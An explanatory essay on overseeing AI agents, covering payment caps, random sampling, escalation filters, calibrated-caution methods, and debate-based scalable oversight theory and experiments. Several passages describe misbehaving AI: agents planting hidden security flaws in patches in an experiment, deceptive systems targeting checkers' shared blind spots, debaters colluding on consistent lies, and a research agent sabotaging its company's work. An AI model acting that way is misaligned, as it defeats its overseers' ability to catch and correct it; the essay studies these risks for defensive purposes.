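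In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the loss of control inevitable, since delegation is a choice. But the insurers also choose freely, and they still reach an outcome neither wants. They could avoid it by making the choice together or by having a government make it for them.

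The wait would give people time to examine a model before it speeds up work on its successor, and competitors under the law would have to wait too. A developer outside the law would gain 60 to 90 days with each model, or 8 to 12 months over four models. How well the proposal works therefore depends on how many serious competitors the law covers.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a company is using regulation for its own benefit. Judging by the game, companies can benefit, since a shared rule raises each insurer's profit from 7 to 10 million,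 but that alone doesn't make the rule bad for the public. The charge is more serious if Anthropic favours rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary international halt on different grounds. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. The same problem would affect an international agreement on pacing. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead rely on deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. In the game, such a threat acts as a penalty that no common government has to impose, though carrying it out could start a war.

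Cheaper review would also change the insurers' incentives, even without a penalty. Suppose an insurer checked only the riskiest payments, at a cost of half a million, and lost only 1 million in business to a rival that checked nothing. Dropping review would then pay only if failures cost less than 1.5 million. If failures cost 5 million, both insurers would keep review, provided that checking a few payments prevented nearly as many failures as checking them all.

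## Control by limits, sampling and escalation

An insurer that checks only its riskiest payments has given up understanding or approving most of what its AI agents do. People long ago gave up following everything that happens in a nuclear power plant or on the deck of an aircraft carrier, and sociologists have argued for decades about how far people can control such systems.

### Are accidents inevitable?

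The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He calls these normal accidents, though they may be very rare, and summarises his theory in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

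His main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve there opened to relieve pressure and then stuck. According to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the staff didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam. Following their training, they also cut back the emergency water supply. Perrow counts four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures melted over half the core, and all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects.

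Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could cause the worst catastrophes. Adding safety devices may not help, because they also add complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

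Perrow's view is close to the collapse claim, with coupling as the main threat. But he doesn't count Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, because avoidable mistakes caused them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers. They found that these operations are too complex for any one person, on or off the ship, to know every task that safe flying requires, so the crew divides the work among small groups. Later studies of such organisations, including air traffic control, credited their safety to expertise, close attention to small problems and a willingness to let front-line workers use their judgement.

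The carriers are good evidence that people can control a system that no individual fully understands, but weaker evidence against Perrow. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the safe systems were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes harm. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could delay or divert flights. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations. Researchers who choose organisations for their good records also can't tell which practices produced those records.

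The accident record doesn't fit Perrow's theory well. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the riskiest systems, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues explain this by pointing out that engineers usually choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a design, so two plants in the same industry can carry very different risks.

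Leveson and colleagues see safety as a property of the whole system. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines. Such accidents happen when nothing effectively constrains how the parts behave together. They see enforcing these constraints as the job of a hierarchy that runs from machines and operators up to managers, regulators and legislators. Each level sends instructions to the one below and gets back information about the results. Nobody has to understand everything, but people at each level need an accurate picture of what they control.

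### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

This record makes it unlikely that complexity alone defeats human control. AI developers can also choose looser designs, for instance by requiring a check on one agent's output before another agent acts on it.

But the organisations with the best records had nearly complete technical knowledge and technology that changed slowly. Air traffic control, for example, had changed little in the 30 years before Leveson and colleagues wrote. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds that mature industries built their safety norms over decades, often after accidents, and that AI developers have not had time to do the same. The title refers to a process that research on the *Challenger* disaster made famous, in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it gradually becomes normal.

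Unlike reactors and aircraft, an AI system can also adapt to its supervisors by learning what they tend to miss, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for an aircraft, because the next round of training may change the behaviour that produced it.

### Permissions, reversibility and escalation

Suppose an insurer's AI agents make 12,000 payments a day and its reviewer can read 120 of them. The insurer can start by limiting what the agents can do. If it caps each payment at $1,000, a day's mistakes could still cost $12 million. Capping the daily total at $3 million reduces the worst case to that amount, even if nobody understands how the agents decide, as long as they can't get around the cap.

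The agents could become ten times as capable without raising the most they can lose in a day. So a widening gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to govern them doesn't by itself make control inadequate, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions.

Making actions reversible gives people time to catch mistakes. If the insurer holds each payment for two days, the reviewer can cancel a whole batch after finding a fault in it, much as the distance between aircraft lets a controller correct a mistake. The hold doesn't help with a fault that takes three weeks to find, and some actions, such as sending a customer's medical records to a stranger, can't be undone.

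Escalation sends rare, high-stakes cases to a person. Suppose 12 of the day's payments would be seriously harmful, and a filter flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. The reviewer has about 131 cases to read, slightly more than a day's work, and about 11 of them are harmful. A reviewer who instead read 120 random payments a day would find a harmful one about once every eight days.

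Most of the flagged cases are still false alarms, though, which can cause approval fatigue. At the 13.6 per cent refusal rate of testers in Anthropic's coding study, the reviewer would stop only one or two of the 12 harmful payments. Anyone can verify a filter that flags large payments, but one that looks for suspicious payments may be another AI system that people have to oversee.

Someone also needs the authority to act on what they find. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, while complexity calls for decisions by people close to the problem, and he saw no clear way to do both. Aircraft carriers avoid this conflict in one important case. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing without knowing the state of the whole operation, because aborting is almost always safe. An insurer could similarly let any employee pause the agents but allow only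 a few people to raise the agents' limits.

### What a random sample can find

A filter finds only what its designers told it to look for, so the insurer also needs to check some payments at random. Suppose that 5 per cent of all payments are faulty, and the reviewer spends the day reading 120 random ones. The chance that all 120 are sound is

0.95^120 ≈ 0.002

so the reviewer is 99.8 per cent likely to find at least one fault. On average, the sample contains six faulty payments. But the day's payments include 600 faulty ones, so 594 of them, or 99 per cent, go unread.

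If the agents made 12 million payments a day with the same fault rate, reading 120 would still give a 99.8 per cent chance of finding a fault, because that chance depends almost entirely on how many payments the reviewer reads. This is a strong reply to the growth premise where volume is concerned. But nearly 600,000 faulty payments would go unread each day. A sample can show that the agents are failing, but the insurer still has to stop or repair them.

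Sampling is therefore good at finding systematic failures but likely to miss a single disaster. One disastrous payment among 12,000 has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer would have to read 11,400 payments to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A long run of good results does not rule out rare disasters either. To be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below *p*, a reviewer has to read about 3/*p* outputs without finding a fault. For a rate of one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read 30,000 outputs, which would take 250 days, and the insurer may have replaced the AI model by then.

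The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of recognising each fault, the chance of finding at least one on a given day falls to 70 per cent, though it rises to 99.8 per cent over five days. Reading more payments won't help if the faults are too difficult for the reviewer to recognise. Some faults also appear only when someone compares many outputs. For example, agents may treat one group of customers unfairly even though each payment looks reasonable on its own.

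### When should an agent ask?

A person's attention goes further if the agent knows when to ask for it. *The Oversight Game* models this as a series of steps. At each step, the agent either plays, which means acting by itself, or asks. At the same time, the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change what happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
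|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Planned action goes ahead | Planned action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Planned action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The main theorem is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing at some step, the switch can't leave the human worse off. This holds under two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ captures what either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. Each player's long-run value *V* is then Φ plus a remainder *U* that depends only on the other player's behaviour:

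*V*(agent) = Φ + *U*(agent)

*V*(human) = Φ + *U*(human)

The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

The proof relies on the fact that switching to play leaves the agent's remainder unchanged, so if the agent does better, Φ must have risen. The human's value changes by the same amount as Φ, plus a change in the human's remainder that can't be negative, so the human's value can't fall.

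These conditions assume much of what an overseer would want to establish. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. An agent that actually pursues this score can't gain at the human's expense, almost by definition. If each player's score can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from the switch, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of 40.

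In one experiment, researchers put lava in the way of an agent that had learned efficient routes across a grid. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the best route, so it corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely. The agent asked and the human oversaw on about 28 per cent of steps, down from about half.

In a second experiment, two language models played the agent and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and only 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but a human overseer may tire or misjudge a risk. The researchers also decided in advance which steps were risky and built penalties for them into training.

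The game deliberately leaves out any way to override an agent that plays. Partial control requires real power to correct or stop an agent, and a person who can intervene only when the agent asks doesn't have that power. Training an agent to ask is therefore better as an addition to fixed permissions than as a replacement.

### Holding failures to a chosen rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask. The agent suggests several actions and gives each a score *U*. One of the options is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score the actions too, and a penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

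*U* − λΔ

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. At zero, the overseers have no influence, and at a high enough level the system always picks the fallback. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst outcome, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the failure rate people are willing to accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one failure.

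Suppose the fallback is always harmless and the system always picks it once λ reaches some level *L*. No losses occur at or above *L*, so λ can never rise past *L* + η. Adding up the updates over *T* actions, starting from λ₀, then gives a limit on the average loss:

average loss ≤ α + [(*L* − λ₀)/η + 1]/*T*

With *L* = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 11,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces. But the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, or the penalty can't rule it out.

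Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one, which served as the fallback. The researchers had the agent hide a security flaw in about half of the thorough patches. Ten copies of a weaker model acted as overseers.

| Setting | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
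| 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate stayed near or below the target, as the theorem guarantees, but with a 5 per cent target the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without oversight. The overseers' judgement seems to have added little. Using the thorough patch on a random 9 per cent of problems and the fallback on the rest would also produce about 5 per cent flawed patches and solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems, nearly as many as the method did.

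Oversight reduced performance less in a text-based game with ethical choices. With a 15 per cent target, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the average reward barely changed, but with a 5 per cent target the reward fell by about a quarter.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls an average and is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. One disaster in 1,000 actions is a rate of only 0.1 per cent, so a system with a 5 per cent target would become more cautious only briefly. The method also needs prompt feedback about failures. If feedback can be up to *D* actions late, the limit rises by *D*/*T*. An insurer that makes 12,000 payments a day and learns of mistakes after 30 days has a *D* of 360,000. It would need about eight years of payments to bring *D*/*T* down to 1 per cent.

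### Safe states, foresight and cost

A harmless fallback may not exist. Similarly, *Regulating AI Agents* doubts rollbacks because they need a safe state to return to. The EU AI Act's Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", which assumes one exists. Even in aviation, whether a fallback is safe depends on the surroundings. Aborting a landing on a carrier is almost always safe because there is little other traffic, but at busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues say the solution there is to change the runways, the procedures or the traffic. An insurer can also create a safe state by keeping enough staff to pay urgent claims while its AI agents are off, but competition encourages it to cut those staff.

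*Regulating AI Agents* also objects that an emergency stop works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for agents in new situations. Dulac and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. Similarly, the insurer's daily ceiling stops payments once they reach the limit, whatever the cause. This works for harms that someone measures, but agents that underpaid certain customers would never reach the ceiling.

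Limits also make systems less useful, though not always. When Leveson and colleagues analysed NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent and make the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget, because engineers had fewer problems to fix late. Those savings come from better design, whereas a limit on what an agent may do makes the agent less useful for as long as it applies.

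The performance lost to caution may grow as AI improves. In the coding test, relying entirely on the fallback meant solving 12 per cent of the problems instead of 29. If a better agent could solve 80 per cent and the fallback still solved 12, the loss would be four times as large, and the agent's owner would have a much stronger reason to abandon the fallback.

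## How AI assistance could let people check work beyond them

An agent's owner could rely less on a cautious fallback if overseers could tell which of the agent's more ambitious proposals were sound. According to the no-rescue premise, AI assistance can't help them do this, because an assistant capable enough to help would also be too capable for them to check. Much of the opposing theory starts from the fact that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

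### Checking and finding

Ten parcels weigh 12, 17, 23, 29, 31, 38, 41, 46, 53 and 58 kilograms, and a driver wants to load exactly 150 kilograms. Trying all 1,024 possible selections by hand could take hours, but anyone can check in seconds that 17 + 29 + 46 + 58 = 150. With 50 parcels there are more than a quadrillion selections, yet checking a proposed one takes at most 49 additions. The driver could therefore use a solver of any ability, honest or not, without knowing how it works.

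Checking is harder if the solver reports that no selection weighs exactly 150 kilograms. There may be a short proof, as there would be if every parcel weighed an even number of kilograms and the target were odd. Without one, the driver has no selection whose weights can be added up as a check. Claims that something is the best are hard to check for the same reason. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of someone who asks where to go on vacation and is told "Alaska". The answer doesn't show whether there is a better destination.

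Many of the most important claims about advanced AI cannot be proved by a single example, such as the claim that a program has no security flaws or that a plan has no disastrous side effects.

### Debate

But a single example can refute such a claim, so Irving and colleagues propose having a second AI system look for that example. Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one wins only if the other loses. Developers train the model by having it debate a copy of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

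In the vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or know about the service. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and after training people can use the model's first answer without a debate.

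A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous, because it follows only one line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and so on:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
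|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 169 | 168 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 37 | 36 |
| 876 to 1,000 | 19 | 18 |
| … | … | … |
| 899 only | 1 | 0 |

After about ten rounds, Alice and Bob are disputing only whether 899 is prime, and the judge can confirm that it isn't, because 29 × 31 = 899. In the earlier rounds, the judge only has to check that Alice's two counts add up to her previous count. A range up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could still have objected, but he would have ended up disputing a correct statement about a single number.

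Bainbridge called it an impossible task for people to check decisions that a computer makes better than they can. In a debate, the judge assesses only the last step in dispute, not the whole decision. Irving and colleagues think this might work even for a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics. The judge may not know what the technical terms mean, but can often see whether one short statement follows from three others.

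### What a judge could settle in principle

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. Trying every selection of parcels is not efficient, because each extra parcel doubles the work.

Take an efficient judge *H* and a question *q*. In a debate, Alice can defend the answer "yes" if

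∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So there is an opening statement *x*₀ from Alice such that, for every reply *x*₁ from Bob, there is a further statement *x*₂ from Alice, and so on, until the judge agrees with Alice. With only *x*₀, the formula describes the parcel puzzle, in which one side presents a solution and the judge checks it.

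Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, debates of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. PSPACE contains no undecidable problems, so the theorem does not conflict with Turing's result.

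In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two earlier values it depends on. For a calculation with *s* simple steps, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. This counts against the matching premise, since the work can double while the judge reads only one more bit.

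Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues treat the link to real AI as an analogy. They warn that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. They also admit that training AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but then the two could win together by telling consistent lies.

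### Breaking up the question or the evaluation

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, has a person break a hard question into easier ones. An AI model answers those, the person combines the answers, and developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues expect amplification to have about the same theoretical reach as debate, but in its basic form it relies on people to think of the right sub-questions. Some problems also take more levels of sub-questions than they would take steps in a debate. Finding the best of 1,000 vacation destinations by comparing two at a time takes ten levels, whereas in a debate the opposing AI only has to name a better destination than the one proposed.

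Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict which outputs they would approve of, and developers use it to train another AI system. When the outputs become too hard for people to rate, the method splits the task into subproblems (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*). Someone rating a long medical report, for example, might use one assistant to check the statistics and another to check the citations, after people had rated both assistants on those simpler jobs. But if an early assistant has a weakness, the systems trained with its help may inherit it.

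### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes only because he knew the right count for each half. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. "We don't have a fix", they wrote in a post that AI Safety Fundamentals' *Debate Update* presents as audio.

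Their clearest example also involves primes. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does, but would have to find a factor to say which. Much internet encryption relies on this being infeasible. Whichever range Bob picks, Alice splits it into ten smaller ranges, and Bob has almost no chance of arriving at a real factor.

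The judge could settle this case with the quick test, but most arguments have no such test. If the judge accepts any argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw, Alice can win by lying, but if the judge rejects any argument that Bob says has a flaw somewhere, honest arguments lose too. The PSPACE theorem is still true, since a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor the number, but no real Bob has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation is the best theoretical support for the no-rescue premise, because the judge can fail even with an honest assistant as capable as the liar.

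### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument, down to steps a person could judge. Bob names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater needs only polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If people's judgements are consistent, the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A human rater could therefore help train an AI system to write long contracts by reading a small, fixed number of sentences from each one.

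Real raters disagree, so in another version Alice also predicts what share of them will give a particular answer. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she predicts that 75 per cent of raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to 75 per cent. The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does depend on *K*, which measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to small shifts in opinion. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate the share to within a fraction of a percentage point. A less cautious design might need far fewer.

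The main assumption is that Alice can produce a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

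### Estimating where the flaw might be

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to short debates in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

For example, Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice must then choose a part that Bob has misjudged and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Alice will usually pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way one level down, Bob's error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so it is very small when Alice hides the flaw.

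Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any argument, Bob can do this with effort comparable to Alice's if Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. Each additional part multiplies their limit on Bob's effort by about eight.

To win, an honest Alice must also know whether each sub-claim is true, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cast only a little doubt on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and each of those findings has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that most studies don't really support the drug is then at most 4 per cent. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two errors ever occur together, the chain is certain to contain an error.

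When Alice has no stable argument for a claim, the method rejects it even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but a developer using the method would lose true conclusions that rest on delicate reasoning.

The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

### When the judge is a person

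*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human judge who makes mistakes. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful party that it doesn't trust. Here, the judge asks an AI system for details of its argument and checks them one at a time. The judge rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

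If each check passes a false claim at most 30 per cent of the time, five checks pass it at most

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that the checks don't even need to be independent, as long as the 30 per cent limit holds for every false claim at every point in the conversation, whatever the AI system has said before.

Checks that each pass 30 per cent of false claims on average may still share a blind spot. Suppose 10 per cent of false claims fall in a blind spot shared by all the checks and always pass, while each check independently passes about 22 per cent of the rest. A single check still passes about 30 per cent of false claims overall, so testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. But five checks together pass just over 10 per cent of false claims, instead of the 0.24 per cent they would pass if their errors were fully independent,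 and adding more checks can't bring the rate below 10 per cent. The rate could be far higher against a deceptive AI system, because a system that discovered the blind spot could choose false claims that all fall in it. Debate doesn't automatically solve this problem, since Alice and Bob are often copies of the same model and may have the same blind spots.

Human error weakens the checks as well. If a check passes a false claim with probability *q* when a person carries it out correctly, and the person does so with probability *c*, the limit on false passes becomes

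1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 30 per cent and *c* at 90 per cent, this is 37 per cent, and five checks pass up to 0.7 per cent of false claims. A true claim must also pass all five checks, and its guaranteed chance of doing so falls to 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Adding checks therefore rejects more true claims as well as more false ones.

Much therefore depends on how likely each check is to reveal a mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If it breaks only one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the conflict, and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time needs more than 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the faulty schedule to 5 per cent. By contrast, when two large tables of numbers have been multiplied incorrectly, a standard randomised test reveals the mistake at least half the time, so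 a few repetitions are enough. Zhang and colleagues haven't measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted system is enough if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If errors in 1 per cent of the judgements would not change the result, the judge can, in one version, spot-check on the order of hundreds of them, however many millions the full task involves. But when the result depends on every judgement being right, as with the schedule, the judge would have to check them all. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no interactive proof of this kind works for every task.

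### Learning how the judge decides

Developers also have to produce debaters that play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier guarantees largely ignore this because they assume debaters already know how the judge decides. In their own model, debaters face a series of questions and learn only from the judge's verdicts. They never see the correct answers, so they can't tell whether they deserved to win.

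In one constructed example, opposing debaters can get half the questions wrong in the worst case, even though each follows the best strategy for avoiding unnecessary losses, while debaters who cooperate get at most one wrong. The judge's mistakes can also do disproportionate damage. If debaters would make at most *d* errors with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of errors proportional to *k* × *d*. By contrast, when a learner is shown the answers directly, *k* wrong ones need not cause many more than *k* errors in the long run. Both debate results are worst cases, and ordinary training may go better, but they show that we can infer little about what training will produce from a proof about perfect players.

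Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring cooperative training. Jiang and colleagues have designed such a method, in which two models try to settle their disagreement or narrow it to one point that a weaker judge can check. However, the researchers assume that the models are not fundamentally dishonest. Cooperation may help honest models learn faster, but it removes the opponent that would expose a dishonest one.

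Lechner and colleagues also doubt the assumption, made in most of the theory, that the gap between people and AI is mainly one of computing power. They think AI is more likely to be ahead because it has learned things about the world that people haven't. If so, a dispute might end in a fact that the judge can't check with a short calculation, and settling it could take an experiment.

### What the oversight case depends on

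The no-rescue premise is false as a claim about what is possible, because a weak judge can get correct answers from much stronger systems under precisely defined mathematical conditions. The premise could still be true of actual AI systems if they don't meet those conditions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debate, doing well at debate must mean that it is mostly honest, it must not become much less honest once in use, and the setting it works in must tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly concern the second condition, and they support it only for arguments that debaters can break into checkable steps and that still hold when a few judgements are wrong.

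These methods depend most on people judging the last step correctly. They all replace a large judgement that people can't make with small ones that they supposedly can, so a blind spot in the small judgements affects everything built on them. The methods also depend on at least one AI system having both the ability and the incentive to expose another's lies. Two copies of a model will be about equally able, but they may not oppose each other, particularly if both could gain by colluding.

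Even if both assumptions hold, the agent would be only mostly honest. That may be enough for an insurer whose payments have a daily cap, but not for a single irreversible decision.

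## Tests of assisted oversight

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether AI assistance helps an overseer. In most experiments, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides whether a stronger model's answer is right. The usual alternative to debate is consultancy, in which an AI adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues against it.

The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that when judges couldn't read the text under discussion, human debaters helped them more than a lone consultant did. Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with AI debaters. In both studies, as Zhang and colleagues note, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others also tested tasks where the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently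 beat letting the judge answer alone. Debaters may therefore have helped mainly by quoting evidence the judge couldn't see.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy agreed or disagreed. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The last column of the table shows the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

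| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
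| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

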